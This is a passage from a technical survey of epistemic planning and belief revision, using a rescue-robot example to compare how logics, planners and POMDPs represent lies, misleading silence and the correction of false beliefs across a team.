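| Kind of statement | Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| successful | true | true | "The bridge has collapsed." |
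| self-refuting | true | false | "The bridge has collapsed and Carrier does not believe it." |
| true lie | false | true | "The bridge is open or Carrier believes that it is." |
| impossible lie | false | false | "The bridge is open." |

The self-refuting example is a Moore sentence, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. It can be true, but once Carrier accepts it, Carrier believes that the bridge has collapsed, which makes the second half false. The true lie is false at first and becomes true when Carrier accepts it. Suppose the bridge has collapsed and Carrier has no opinion, so that both halves are false. Carrier knows that it does not believe the bridge is open, so it concludes that the first half must be true. It now believes that the bridge is open, which makes the second half true.

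These statements can cause errors in a simple planner that adds the content of every accepted message to the receivers' beliefs. If Scout broadcasts the Moore sentence to the team, Medic would store "Carrier does not believe that the bridge has collapsed", which the broadcast has made false. Medic might then send Carrier an unnecessary message or drive north to look for it. A product update avoids the error by computing what each agent believes after hearing the message.

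Yamada (2026), in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements*, proves that some true lies, which become true when announced, become false again when repeated, whereas a successful statement stays true however often someone announces it. The proof also refutes a conjecture by Ågotnes and colleagues about which patterns of true and false can occur.

### Misleading by silence

Van Ditmarsch argues that leaving something unsaid can be a lie when everyone knows a rule about when to speak or act, though some philosophers hold that it never is. His example is the muddy children puzzle, in which each child sees the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks the children to step forward if they know whether they are muddy.

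Suppose there are three children and only the first is muddy. That child sees two clean faces and should step forward at once, but doesn't. The second child sees one muddy face and reasons that if its own face were clean, the first child would have stepped forward. So it wrongly concludes that it is muddy too. The first child's inaction misleads the third child in the same way.

Rules like this are useful to robots because silence uses no bandwidth. In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) show that if a reliable sender must send a message unless it knows that some condition holds, and no message arrives in time, then the receiver knows that the condition holds. However, as *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) points out, a process that never sends anything at a given time conveys nothing by staying silent then.

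Suppose Scout must radio at 9:30 unless it knows that the bridge is open. Silence then means "the bridge is open", and it can be false in the same ways. Scout lies if it stays silent after seeing the collapse, and bluffs if it stays silent while unsure. If it hasn't seen the collapse and relies on its 9:00 observation, its silence is truthful but false.

The wording of the rule matters too. If Scout must radio only when it has *seen* the collapse, a Scout that never went near the river follows the rule by staying silent. Carrier is then justified in concluding only that Scout has not seen a collapse. If Carrier concludes that the bridge is open, that belief may be false even though nobody has broken the rule.

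Scout's silence may also mean that Scout has broken down. Goren and Moses show that if Scout can fail, Carrier can infer from its silence only that the bridge is open or that something has failed. They restore the inference with a "silent choir" of f + 1 agents that all have a duty to speak up. If at most f agents can crash, at least one member of the choir is still working, and *Fire!* (2021) notes that the receiver can rely on that agent's silence. The guarantee covers crashes but not honest mistakes. Two working robots that both saw the bridge open at 9:00 and have not looked since will both stay silent, even if it has closed.

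### What these logics leave out

Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out the sender's intention. A planner does not need it to predict what Carrier will believe after one message, since a lie and a truthful message have the same effect on Carrier. *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements* (Pham, Son and Pontelli, 2023) reports that earlier epistemic planners could not produce plans containing lies or misleading announcements, and presents EFP3.0, which can. Intention matters more over several messages. A Scout with a faulty camera may be wrong only about what it sees, while a hostile Scout will choose its next lie to do damage. Van Ditmarsch's agents can sometimes detect a lie but do not change how they treat the liar afterwards.

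These logics also lack graded trust, which is a more serious gap for planning. An agent believes a message completely or not at all, and no number of independent witnesses can make it more confident. A real Carrier might be 60 percent sure that the bridge is open, which could justify going to look at it but not sending all the supplies that way. Even the revising receiver's ranking only orders possibilities, without showing how much more likely one is than another.

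The logics also assume that every message arrives instantly and intact. This assumption fails on a poor radio link, and the failure affects plans because Scout may believe it has warned Carrier when the warning never arrived. A modeller can partly fix this by adding an event in which the message gets lost, so that Scout remains unsure whether Carrier heard it. But the planner must then consider more possibilities after every message, and it still has no probabilities to help it decide whether to resend the warning.

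## Correcting a false belief

Suppose Scout saw the bridge collapse while Carrier was out of range, and now radios the truth to Carrier. Under the product update, Carrier then believes every statement, including contradictions, when the message should have corrected its false belief about the bridge.

### How the truth removes every link

After the collapse that Carrier missed, the model has two worlds. The bridge has collapsed at (w, c), the actual world, and still stands at (w, n). From (w, c), Scout's link leads back to (w, c) and Carrier's leads to (w, n). Scout's message is an event model with a single event, a, whose precondition is that the bridge has collapsed. Both robots know that the message went out, so both link a to itself. The product update then runs as before:

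1. The precondition holds at (w, c) but not at (w, n), so the only new world is the pair of (w, c) and a.
2. The facts carry over, so the bridge has collapsed there.
3. Scout had a link from (w, c) to itself and keeps it. Carrier's only link from (w, c) led to (w, n), which no longer exists, so Carrier has no link.

Carrier has no possible worlds left, which is the same state as a credulous receiver that has accepted a contradiction, so it "believes" both that the bridge has collapsed and that it is open. Scout's link leads to this same world, so Scout believes that Carrier believes both.

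Driving to the river to look would not help Carrier either. *Recent Improvements to Action Language mA* (Son, 2024) gives the example of an agent that believes a coin shows tails, looks at it, sees heads and loses its only link. The product update can keep or delete links but never add them, so no later message can restore the lost link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the same problem without possible worlds. In classical logic, the only inconsistent set of beliefs closed under consequence is the set of all statements, so an agent that reaches it keeps no trace of its earlier beliefs.

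An agent can lose all its links even if its only false belief is about what another agent knows. In an example from Smets's *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics*, Charles secretly peeks at a coin and sees heads. Alice does not know which face is up and believes that Charles does not know either. When he privately tells her that he knows it is heads, she loses all her links, because he was ignorant in every world she considered possible. The same would happen to Carrier if it had no opinion about the bridge and was sure that Scout had none either.

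### Putting a link back

The most direct repair is to add the missing link. If an agent considers the event possible but none of its old worlds fits, Son's version adds a link for that agent from the new world back to the same world. Carrier then correctly believes that the bridge has collapsed.

Carrier may also learn things that nobody told it. Suppose it wrongly believes that the bridge is open and is unsure whether Medic's battery is charged. The battery is in fact charged, and the added link leads only to the actual world, so a message about the bridge also convinces Carrier that the battery is charged. Son therefore adds further links between worlds that the agent could not previously tell apart. This restores the uncertainty, but in another of Son's examples it also makes an agent lose a true belief unrelated to the message. Son concludes that these further links need to be added more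 selectively.

### A second set of worlds to fall back on

*Simultaneous Representation of Knowledge and Belief for Epistemic Planning with Belief Revision* (Buckingham, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2020) gives every agent two relations over possible worlds, one for knowledge and one for belief. The knowledge relation satisfies S5, so the worlds an agent considers possible under it always include the actual world. The belief relation satisfies KD45 and may leave the actual world out. When new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, the agent forms new beliefs using worlds from its knowledge relation.

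To apply this to the bridge example, we have to change how we describe the missed collapse. Carrier believes, but does not know, that nothing happened, so it has a belief link from c to n, as before, and knowledge links between c and n in both directions. After the collapse, Carrier believes it is in (w, n) but cannot rule out (w, c). Scout's message fits none of the worlds Carrier believes in, but it fits (w, c), so Carrier's new belief link leads there.

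In *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024) require that every belief link is also a knowledge link, and that an agent has the same belief links at any two worlds it cannot tell apart. They also assume that knowledge comes only from observation. At 9:00 Scout is watching the bridge and knows that it is open. When Scout drives on, it still believes that the bridge is open, but this is now a "lucky belief", which is true but no longer knowledge. The belief becomes false when the bridge collapses at 9:20. If engineers rebuilt the bridge overnight, the belief would become lucky again without Scout receiving any message.

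A message that might be false must not remove knowledge links. Otherwise, a lie could rule out the actual world for Carrier, who would then have no true alternative to return to. Buckingham and colleagues' method accommodates false announcements.

The two relations alone do not determine which worlds the agent should adopt. Carrier may be unable to rule out several worlds where the bridge has fallen, with the tunnel clear in some and flooded in others. If it adopts them all, it stops believing that the tunnel is clear, even though Scout never mentioned the tunnel.

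### Ranking the worlds

A plausibility model ranks the worlds that each agent cannot rule out. Baltag and Smets used this approach to build belief revision into dynamic epistemic logic in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008). An agent knows what is true in all the worlds it cannot rule out, and believes what is true in the most plausible of them. If new information rules out the most plausible worlds, the agent believes what is true in the most plausible ones that remain. The ranking therefore determines in advance what the agent would believe if it learned that it was wrong.

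Smets distinguishes three ways of taking in a message, depending on how far the agent trusts the source. The agent can delete every world that conflicts with the message (an *update*), move every world that fits it above the rest (a *radical upgrade*), or move only the highest-ranked world that fits it to the top (a *conservative upgrade*). The table shows Carrier's ranking before and after Scout says that the bridge is down.

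| Rank | Before the message | Update: Scout is infallible | Radical upgrade: Scout is highly trusted | Conservative upgrade: Scout is barely trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bridge open, tunnel clear | bridge down, tunnel clear | bridge down, tunnel clear | bridge down, tunnel clear |
| 2 | bridge down, tunnel clear | bridge down, tunnel flooded | bridge down, tunnel flooded | bridge open, tunnel clear |
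| 3 | bridge open, tunnel flooded | (deleted) | bridge open, tunnel clear | bridge open, tunnel flooded |
| 4 | bridge down, tunnel flooded | (deleted) | bridge open, tunnel flooded | bridge down, tunnel flooded |

In all three cases, Carrier now believes that the bridge is down and the tunnel is clear, so it would drive south. The cases differ if Medic then reports that the tunnel is flooded and Carrier accepts the report. After a radical upgrade, the bridge is down in the most plausible world with a flooded tunnel, so Carrier stays put. After a conservative upgrade, the bridge is open in the most plausible such world, so Carrier returns to its false belief that the bridge is open and drives north, although nobody has mentioned the bridge again.

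Deleting worlds is safe only if the source is infallible. If Scout were wrong, Carrier would have deleted the actual world, and the next true report about the bridge would contradict every world left. A robot with fallible teammates should therefore reorder its worlds instead of deleting any.

For several agents, Baltag and Smets rank events as well as worlds by plausibility. Their *Action-Priority Rule* orders the new worlds by the plausibility of the event first, and uses the old ranking of worlds only where the events are equally plausible. Carrier finds it more plausible that nothing happened (n) than that the bridge collapsed (c), but does not rule out c, so (w, n) ranks above (w, c). When Scout's message arrives, Carrier finds it more plausible that the message is true than that it is false. This ranking takes priority over the old one, so (w, c) becomes the most plausible world. With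 the same rule, Alice in the coin example can now conclude that Charles peeked.

The drawback is that someone must supply the rankings. A designer who knows what Carrier believes must still decide what Carrier would believe in every case where it turned out to be wrong.

### What counts as a rational correction

Belief revision theory judges methods like these by general standards. The best known are the AGM postulates, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published them in 1985. There are six basic ones, here put in terms of Carrier receiving a message:

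- *Closure*: Carrier believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
- *Success*: Carrier believes the message.
- *Inclusion*: Carrier adds nothing that does not follow from its old beliefs and the message together.
- *Vacuity*: if the message is compatible with Carrier's old beliefs, Carrier keeps them all and adds whatever now follows.
- *Consistency*: Carrier's new beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the message contradicts itself.
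- *Extensionality*: two logically equivalent messages have the same effect.

Two supplementary postulates concern messages with two parts. If Carrier would still think the tunnel might be flooded after accepting that the bridge is down, then hearing "the bridge is down and the tunnel is flooded" should have the same effect as accepting the first part and simply adding the second.

The product update breaks Consistency when Carrier hears the truth. If Carrier instead falls back on the nearest worlds that fit the message, the update satisfies all eight postulates. This follows from a 1988 result by Adam Grove, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Success is the most disputed postulate, because an agent may reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept from anyone. It also fails for Moore sentences, which become false when the listener accepts them, so the theory usually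 covers only beliefs about the world, not beliefs about beliefs.

The postulates also permit an agent to discard all its old beliefs whenever a message contradicts one of them. For example, when Carrier receives the news about the bridge, it could also discard its belief about where the supplies are.

How an agent should revise its beliefs also depends on whether a message corrects an old error or reports a change. Suppose Carrier believes that exactly one of the two routes is open, but doesn't know which. If it hears that the tunnel is open, it should conclude that the bridge is closed. It should not draw that conclusion if it hears that a crew has just opened the tunnel, because the bridge may have been the open route all along. The AGM postulates deal only with the first kind of message. One remedy is to attach a time to each belief, which would also work for a robot whose map entries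 become outdated.

In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates for an agent that receives one message after another:

- *DP1*: if the second message implies the first, the result is the same as if only the second had arrived.
- *DP2*: the same holds if the second message contradicts the first.
- *DP3*: if the second message alone would leave Carrier believing the first, Carrier still believes the first after hearing both.
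- *DP4*: if the second message alone would not make Carrier reject the first, hearing both does not make Carrier reject it either.

The idea behind them is that a message about the bridge may move worlds with a fallen bridge up relative to worlds with a standing one, but should not change the order within either group. Both upgrades in the table meet this condition.

### One model for everybody's beliefs

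These postulates were written for a single agent. In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, Thielscher and Son (2026) extend them to the kind of possible-worlds model that epistemic planners use, which contains the beliefs of a whole team. They consider how this model should change when one agent comes to believe something about the world.

The consistency postulate needed the most adjustment. The statements true at the actual world never contradict each other, even when one of them is "Carrier believes a contradiction". Thielscher and Son therefore test each agent's beliefs separately, and an agent's beliefs are inconsistent exactly when it has no links. They split the postulate in two. The agent that receives the news must end up with consistent beliefs, and no other agent's beliefs may become inconsistent as a result. Postulates that compare beliefs before and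 after the news cover only beliefs about the world, so the postulates put no limits on how higher-order beliefs change.

Their simplest method is *full-meet* revision. If the news is compatible with what the agent believes, the agent drops the worlds that conflict with the news. If the news contradicts the agent's beliefs, the method discards the whole model, starts again from one in which no agent has an opinion about anything, and adds the news. This satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates. But when Carrier learns that the bridge is down, Medic also loses all its beliefs about the world, even though it has heard nothing, and comes to believe that Carrier has no opinion about the bridge.

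Full-meet revision also satisfies DP1, DP3 and DP4, but fails DP2. Suppose Carrier has no opinion about the bridge, and Medic believes that the tunnel is clear. If Carrier hears only that the bridge is down, Medic keeps this belief. But if Carrier first hears that the bridge is open and then that it is down, the second message contradicts the first, and the model discards all earlier beliefs, including Medic's belief about the tunnel. The method also fails a stricter postulate called *Independence*, which requires Carrier to still believe the first message after hearing both, unless the second alone would have made Carrier believe the opposite.

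Thielscher and Son then use event models to build a gentler method. If Carrier already believes that the bridge is open, the method edits each world Carrier considers possible, changing "open" to "down" and leaving the rest unchanged as far as possible. The other agents think nothing has happened and keep their beliefs about the world. The method again satisfies the generalised AGM postulates, but satisfies DP1 and DP2 only under extra conditions.

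The two-route case shows how DP2 fails. Carrier believes that exactly one route is open. Someone falsely tells it that the bridge is open, so it drops the world where only the tunnel is open. Then Scout tells it that the bridge is closed. Carrier edits its remaining world and concludes that both routes are closed. If it had heard only Scout's message, it would have correctly believed that the tunnel was open. A plausibility ranking avoids this error because the false message would have moved the open-tunnel world down the ranking instead of eliminating it.

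Thielscher and Son state a theorem that a variant that edits every world, whatever the agent believed before, satisfies all the postulates. However, they write in their closing discussion that the methods in the paper satisfy "most but not all of them". The example of the two routes supports the more cautious statement. When Carrier hears that the tunnel is open, Vacuity requires it to conclude that the bridge is closed. Carrier cannot conclude this under the variant, which turns the world where only the bridge is open into one where both routes are open.

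Therefore, no method for repeated correction yet seems to meet every standard on a single shared model. Thielscher and Son suggest that such a method may need some ordering of models or a weaker version of DP2. They also leave open what the postulates should require of higher-order beliefs and how their methods compare with plausibility models. The lack of requirements for higher-order beliefs is a problem for a team because a correction can easily leave members wrong about what the others believe.

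### Correcting one robot or the whole team

Correcting one agent's false belief privately can give another agent a new one. Suppose it is common belief between Carrier and Medic that the bridge is open, when it is actually closed. Scout radios the truth to Carrier alone, and Carrier revises its belief by any method that works. Medic still thinks that Carrier believes the bridge is open, which was true before the correction but is now false.

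Scout might then radio Medic privately as well. If neither robot suspects that the other has heard, the result is this model:

| World | Bridge | Carrier's link leads to | Medic's link leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, actual | down | u₂ | u₃ |
| u₂ | down | u₂ | u₄ |
| u₃ | down | u₄ | u₃ |
| u₄ | open | u₄ | u₄ |

From u₁, each robot's own link leads to a world where the bridge is down, so both robots correctly believe that it is down. But following Carrier's link and then Medic's leads to u₄, where the bridge is open, and so does following Medic's link and then Carrier's. Each robot therefore believes that the other still thinks the bridge is open. If each sets out to fetch the other, both drive north to a bridge they believe is down.

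Scout could add "and I have told Carrier" to its message to Medic. Medic would then be right about what Carrier believes, but Carrier would still be wrong about what Medic believes until Scout called Carrier again, and Medic would not know about that call. Each private message corrects one level of belief and leaves an error at the next. A single message that both robots hear, and know the other hears, can correct all the levels at once. If both accept it, the collapse becomes a common belief.

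An agent that notices a correction but doesn't learn what was said can keep its own false belief. Son distinguishes full observers of an announcement, who learn its content, from partial observers, who know only that others have learned whether something is true. Suppose Scout tells Carrier that the bridge is closed, and Medic notices Scout telling Carrier about the bridge but can't make out the words. Medic considers only worlds with an open bridge possible, so it concludes that Scout said "open". It now believes that Scout confirmed Carrier's belief that the bridge is open, when Scout actually corrected it.

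Both robots must also trust the message, and know that they both do. Smets calls this a joint upgrade, where it is common knowledge that all the agents take the message in the same way. If everyone knows that Medic ignores Scout, a broadcast corrects only Carrier's belief, but Carrier can allow for Medic's mistake. Carrier drives through the tunnel alone if it wrongly assumes that Medic trusts Scout.

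Even when everyone hears and accepts a correction, teammates who held the same beliefs for different reasons can end up disagreeing. The following river scenario adapts an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about two people and a vote. Carrier and Medic both believe that the bridge and the tunnel are open. Carrier has seen both, but Medic has seen only the bridge and inferred that the tunnel is open from a rule that floods close either both routes or neither. When Scout announces that the bridge is closed, Carrier still believes that the tunnel is open and drives south. Medic keeps its rule, concludes that the tunnel is closed too, and stays where it is. To get the supplies across, Scout would have to announce both that the bridge is closed and that the tunnel is open.

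## What planning formalisms can express about mistaken agents

Even if every robot can revise its beliefs, Scout still has to decide whom to call, in what order, and who else should hear. Epistemic planners automatically search for a sequence of actions that settles these choices. They differ in which mistaken beliefs they can represent, and the most expressive planners cannot guarantee an answer.

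### A planning task about beliefs

In classical planning, a state is a list of true facts and a goal is a condition on those facts. Epistemic planning uses a possible-worlds model as the state, so the goal can also be about what agents believe. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) defines an epistemic planning task as an initial model, a finite set of actions and a goal formula. Each action is an event model. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that can be carried out in order, after which the goal formula is true.

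Here is such a task for the rescue robots. Scout has seen the bridge collapse, but Carrier and Medic haven't, and both take it to be common belief that the bridge is open. The initial model has two worlds. The bridge is down in d, the actual world, and open in u. Scout's link from d leads back to d, while Carrier's and Medic's links from d lead to u. All links from u lead back to u. Scout is on the riverbank, where its radio reaches only Carrier, but from a nearby ridge it would reach both. It has three actions:

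- *call*: from the bank, Scout tells Carrier that the bridge is down, and Medic notices nothing.
- *climb*: Scout drives up to the ridge, and everyone notices.
- *broadcast*: from the ridge, Scout tells Carrier and Medic together that the bridge is down.

Carrier should stop believing that the bridge is open, and Medic should believe that Carrier has been told. With o for "the bridge is open", C for Carrier and M for Medic, the goal formula is:

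¬B_C o ∧ B_M B_C ¬o

The plan *call* achieves only the first half of the goal, because Medic still thinks that Carrier believes the bridge is open. The plan *climb, broadcast* achieves both halves if the planner can revise beliefs. Under the plain product update, the broadcast would leave Carrier with no links. Carrier would then believe everything, so the first half would fail.

If the modeller had written the first half of the goal as B_C ¬o ("Carrier believes that the bridge is down"), a planner using the plain product update would report success, because an agent without links believes that too. A goal that requires a belief should therefore also require that the agent not believe the opposite.

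### Whose view the planner takes

The initial model marks d as the actual world, so whoever runs the search knows that the bridge is down. Burigana and Fabiano call this a global state, the view of an omniscient outside observer. An agent can also plan from its own local state, which marks every world the agent considers possible, and the plan must then work from all of them.

Scout's local state marks only d, so Scout finds the same plan as the outside observer. Carrier's local state marks only u, where the bridge is open. Both of Scout's messages require the bridge to be down, so from Carrier's view neither can occur, and Carrier finds no plan that reaches the goal. If Carrier instead looks for a way to get the supplies across, it finds the plan of driving north with Medic. The planner will confirm this plan because it works in u.

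### Why an unrestricted search may never end

Dynamic epistemic logic, which uses possible-worlds models and event models, is the most expressive of the logical approaches. It can represent false beliefs nested to any depth, secret events, lies, and actions that leave agents less certain than before. But according to Engesser and colleagues, Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that planning with it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every epistemic planning task whether a plan exists. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) gives another proof.

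A classical task with 20 yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ states, about a million, so a search can eventually try them all. Possible-worlds models have no such limit, because each further private call between Scout and a teammate can add worlds. A planner that tries all plans with one action, then all plans with two, and so on will find a plan if there is one, but may search forever if there is none. Bolander and Andersen used this unlimited growth to simulate any computer program with these models. An algorithm that could decide whether any given planning task has a plan could therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

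Restricting the actions can restore the guarantee. For example, if every action is a truthful public announcement, the model can only lose worlds, so the search must end. Some restricted versions are PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, so a planner can solve them with memory polynomial in the task's size, though it may need exponential time. But Engesser and colleagues point out that these versions typically forbid actions that increase uncertainty, which excludes most false-belief stories. The collapse that Carrier missed is such an action, since the model had one world before it and two afterwards.

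### Describing actions without drawing event models

An action language lets a modeller describe an action in a few statements, from which a program builds the event model. In the language mA*, the modeller could describe the collapse like this:

- *collapse* causes the bridge not to be open
- Scout observes *collapse*
- Carrier observes *collapse* if Carrier is watching

The original version of mA* checks these conditions only in the actual world. This gives the wrong result when Carrier watches through a camera that Scout does not know about. Because Carrier is watching, the program treats it as an observer in every world of the model, including those Scout considers possible. Scout then believes that Carrier knows about the collapse, when it should believe that Carrier missed it.

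*Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by checking the conditions in every world. For an action that changes the world, its program creates one event for each set of observers that occurs in some world, plus one in which nothing happens. For the hidden camera, the program produces the same three events that a modeller had to work out by hand with standard event models.

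The method also covers messages. In one of the paper's examples, A learns a fact by phone and assumes that B is not listening, but B has hacked the phone. Both know the fact, but A believes that B doesn't. This differs from the hidden-camera case, where Scout thinks Carrier is wrong, because A thinks B is merely ignorant. Under this method, an announcement no longer automatically becomes common belief among everyone who hears it, since a listener may not know who else heard it.

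In this version, announcements must be true, and the paper leaves open whether agents' beliefs always stay consistent. Other extensions of mA* deal with lies and with correcting false beliefs. In 2021, Fabiano and colleagues added trust and lies to EFP, a planner in this family. A trustful listener accepts an announcement, a mistrustful one comes to believe the opposite, and a stubborn one keeps its earlier belief. If Carrier is mistrustful, such a planner could correct Carrier's belief about the bridge by having Scout falsely announce that the bridge is open.

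### Turning nested beliefs into ordinary facts

A planner can also avoid possible-worlds models. In *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021) translate beliefs into yes-or-no facts that any fast classical planner can handle. For example, "Medic believes that Carrier believes that the bridge is open" becomes a single fact, which the classical planner processes without using its internal structure.

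The translation therefore has to build the logic of belief into the actions. If an action makes Carrier believe that the bridge is down, the translation adds effects that delete "Carrier believes that the bridge is open" and add "Carrier considers it possible that the bridge is down". The translation can also add beliefs about beliefs. The modeller states when each agent is aware of an action, for example when the agent is within radio range. If Medic is aware of the broadcast, the translation adds "Medic believes that Carrier believes that the bridge is down". Limiting nested beliefs to a depth of two is enough for the rescue task.

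Revision needs no separate mechanism, because a new belief replaces whatever contradicts it. The modeller can also make an effect depend on trust, so that Carrier believes Scout's report only if it trusts Scout. If the planning agent believes Carrier trusts Scout, it concludes that Carrier now believes the report. If it believes Carrier does not trust Scout, its view of Carrier's beliefs stays the same. If it is unsure, it stops assuming that Carrier still holds the opposite belief. To allow a lie, the modeller removes the precondition that the announcement be true.

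The main cost comes from the depth limit. Muise and colleagues tested the planner on a task in which agents walk between rooms and announce facts, truthfully or not, to anyone within earshot:

| Agents | Depth limit | Yes-or-no facts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.13 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.82 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 59 seconds |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | ran out of memory |

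In the last case, the translation alone took almost half an hour. Muise and colleagues say most of the interesting uses they have found need a depth of only one or two.

They also compared their translation-based planner with EFP 2.0 on a task about spreading secrets. With four agents, four goals and a depth of one, their planner took about half a second and EFP 2.0 took 45 minutes, partly because the task included facts irrelevant to the goal. When the researchers removed these facts by hand, EFP 2.0 took 100 seconds, and on one task of depth two it was about ten times faster than their planner. EFP 2.0 slows little as depth increases, and it can handle formulas containing "or", which their planner cannot.

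The lack of "or" matters for a rescue team. Carrier may believe that exactly one route is open without knowing which. It may also believe that Scout has found out whether the bridge is open, without knowing what Scout found. The translation can represent either belief only if the modeller adds a fact for it by hand and makes sure that every action updates that fact correctly.

The planning is from the viewpoint of one agent, whose beliefs make up the whole state. The agent may be wrong about the world and about its teammates, but it assumes that it can decide what they all do.

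*A general multi-agent epistemic planner based on higher-order belief change* (Wan, Fang and Liu, 2021) describes a planner that can represent beliefs containing "or". It builds on a 2017 planner by Huang and colleagues, which stores beliefs as formulas and revises or updates them after each action. Goals, preconditions and effects can be arbitrary formulas about what agents believe, although the language does not include common belief in general. Plans can also branch on what an agent observes. For example, a plan could send Scout to look at the bridge, then Carrier and Medic north if it is open and south if it is down. However, reasoning with such formulas takes a lot of computation. With more than one agent, even checking whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-hard.

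### Believing what one last saw

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Planning with Multi-Agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives*, derive beliefs from the history of what each agent could see, assuming that an agent keeps believing what it last saw. The planner stores only the physical states and computes a belief when a goal or precondition includes it.

In this version of the bridge example, Scout stays on the bank all morning, while Carrier leaves just after 9:00:

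| Time | Bridge | Does Scout see it? | Does Carrier see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | open | yes | yes |
| 9:10 | open | yes | no |
| 9:20 | down | yes | no |

At 9:20, Scout sees that the bridge is down. Carrier last saw the bridge at 9:00, so it falsely believes that the bridge is open.

The planner works out what Scout believes about Carrier's belief by reconstructing the morning as Scout saw it and applying the rule to Carrier within that reconstruction. Scout saw Carrier leave after 9:00, when the bridge was still open, so Scout correctly believes that Carrier thinks it is open. In Carrier's version of the morning, the bridge never fell and Scout is still looking at it, so Carrier believes that Scout thinks the bridge is open. The product update produced the same beliefs, but this method does not require anyone to write an event model.

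Correcting the belief is just as simple. If Carrier sees the bridge through a hidden camera at 9:30, its last sighting is of a fallen bridge, so it now believes the bridge is down. Scout does not know about the camera, so it now has a false belief about what Carrier believes.

Hu and colleagues report that their planner solved existing benchmarks more efficiently than the best earlier system. It could also represent some problems infeasible for planners that encode everything as yes-or-no facts.

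The rule is somewhat unrealistic, because Carrier stays just as sure of the bridge after a week as after a minute. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (2026) partly addresses this by letting agents predict changes from what they have seen. If Carrier saw the river at 1.0 metres at 9:00 and at 1.2 metres at 9:10, it could expect 1.4 metres at 9:20. Such predictions would not help with the bridge, which looked the same each time Carrier saw it before it fell.

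### Two bits for each belief

Engesser and colleagues also make beliefs depend on observation, but they record each belief directly with two yes-or-no facts. One fact says whether the agent has a true belief about something. The other says whether it has a "mere belief", which means that it believes something without currently observing it. Together they distinguish four cases:

| Carrier's attitude to the bridge | True belief? | Mere belief? |
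|---|---|---|
| observes it | yes | no |
| has a lucky belief | yes | yes |
| has a false belief | no | yes |
| has no belief | no | no |

When the bridge falls, the planner reverses the entry that records whether an agent's belief about the bridge is true. It does this for every agent that has a belief about the bridge but doesn't know its state, so Carrier's belief, which was true by luck, becomes false.

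The same two facts can describe beliefs about beliefs up to a depth of two, which is enough to describe the hidden camera example. Carrier stops observing the bridge, and then Scout stops observing Carrier. Carrier then switches on the camera, so Scout now wrongly thinks that Carrier has a mere belief about the bridge. When the bridge falls, Scout wrongly concludes that Carrier's belief has become false.

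Engesser and colleagues prove that planning in this system is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. The system can therefore represent and correct false beliefs about beliefs without making planning fall in a harder complexity class. For example, if Scout later notices the camera, it gives up its false belief about Carrier.

The system takes little computation because it leaves a lot out. Its only actions are changing the world and starting or stopping an observation, so Scout cannot send a message, and Carrier and Medic would have to look at the bridge together to reach the goal of the rescue task. The system also cannot describe a Scout that sees that Carrier is not watching the bridge but has no idea what Carrier believes about it. And agents never become unsure of something they believed, which Engesser and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

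### Planning with probabilities

None of these logical planners can express that Carrier is 70 percent sure. For that, a team can use a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or decentralised POMDP. This model specifies the possible states of the world, each agent's possible actions, the probabilities of their results, the probabilities of what each agent will observe, and a reward that the whole team shares. The solution is a joint policy.

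Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the bridge is down. Scout always reports correctly, but the radio reverses one message in ten. If Carrier hears "down", the probability that the bridge really is down is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

If Carrier hears "open", the probability is about 0.03. Under the best policy, Carrier might go south after hearing "down" or check the bridge first, depending on how long a check takes and how bad a wrong turn would be.

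A decentralised POMDP does not explicitly represent beliefs about beliefs, so "Medic believes that Carrier has been told" cannot be a goal. The planner computes the policies of Carrier and Medic together, allowing for what each is likely to have heard. It is usually outside the team and runs before the mission. It needs accurate probabilities, but not information about whether the bridge is actually down. If its model understates how often the radio fails, every agent's policy will be based on that error. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that solving a decentralised POMDP for a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents, so the worst cases need more than polynomial time.

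An interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, includes beliefs about other agents. Each agent plans for itself and assigns probabilities to combinations of a physical state and a model of the other agent. That model covers what the other agent believes, what it can do and what it wants. It may also contain a model of the first agent, and so on down to a fixed depth.

In the radio example, suppose that Scout broadcasts to Carrier and Medic and that errors strike each receiver independently. Medic hears "down", so it is 69 percent sure that the bridge is down. The probability that Carrier also heard "down" is then

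0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 ≈ 0.65

Medic therefore thinks there is a 65 percent chance that Carrier is 69 percent sure the bridge is down, and a 35 percent chance that Carrier is only 3 percent sure. Medic may well ask Carrier before driving south.

Because each agent can have its own goals, the models can include a hostile Scout that lies. But if Carrier starts by giving zero probability to a lying Scout, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Ruling out the true model in this way is the probabilistic counterpart of deleting the actual world. The computation required also grows quickly with the depth of nested models. To predict what Medic will do, Carrier must solve Medic's planning problem for every model of Medic it considers possible, and each of these can require solving several models of Carrier.

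### A common language and faster search

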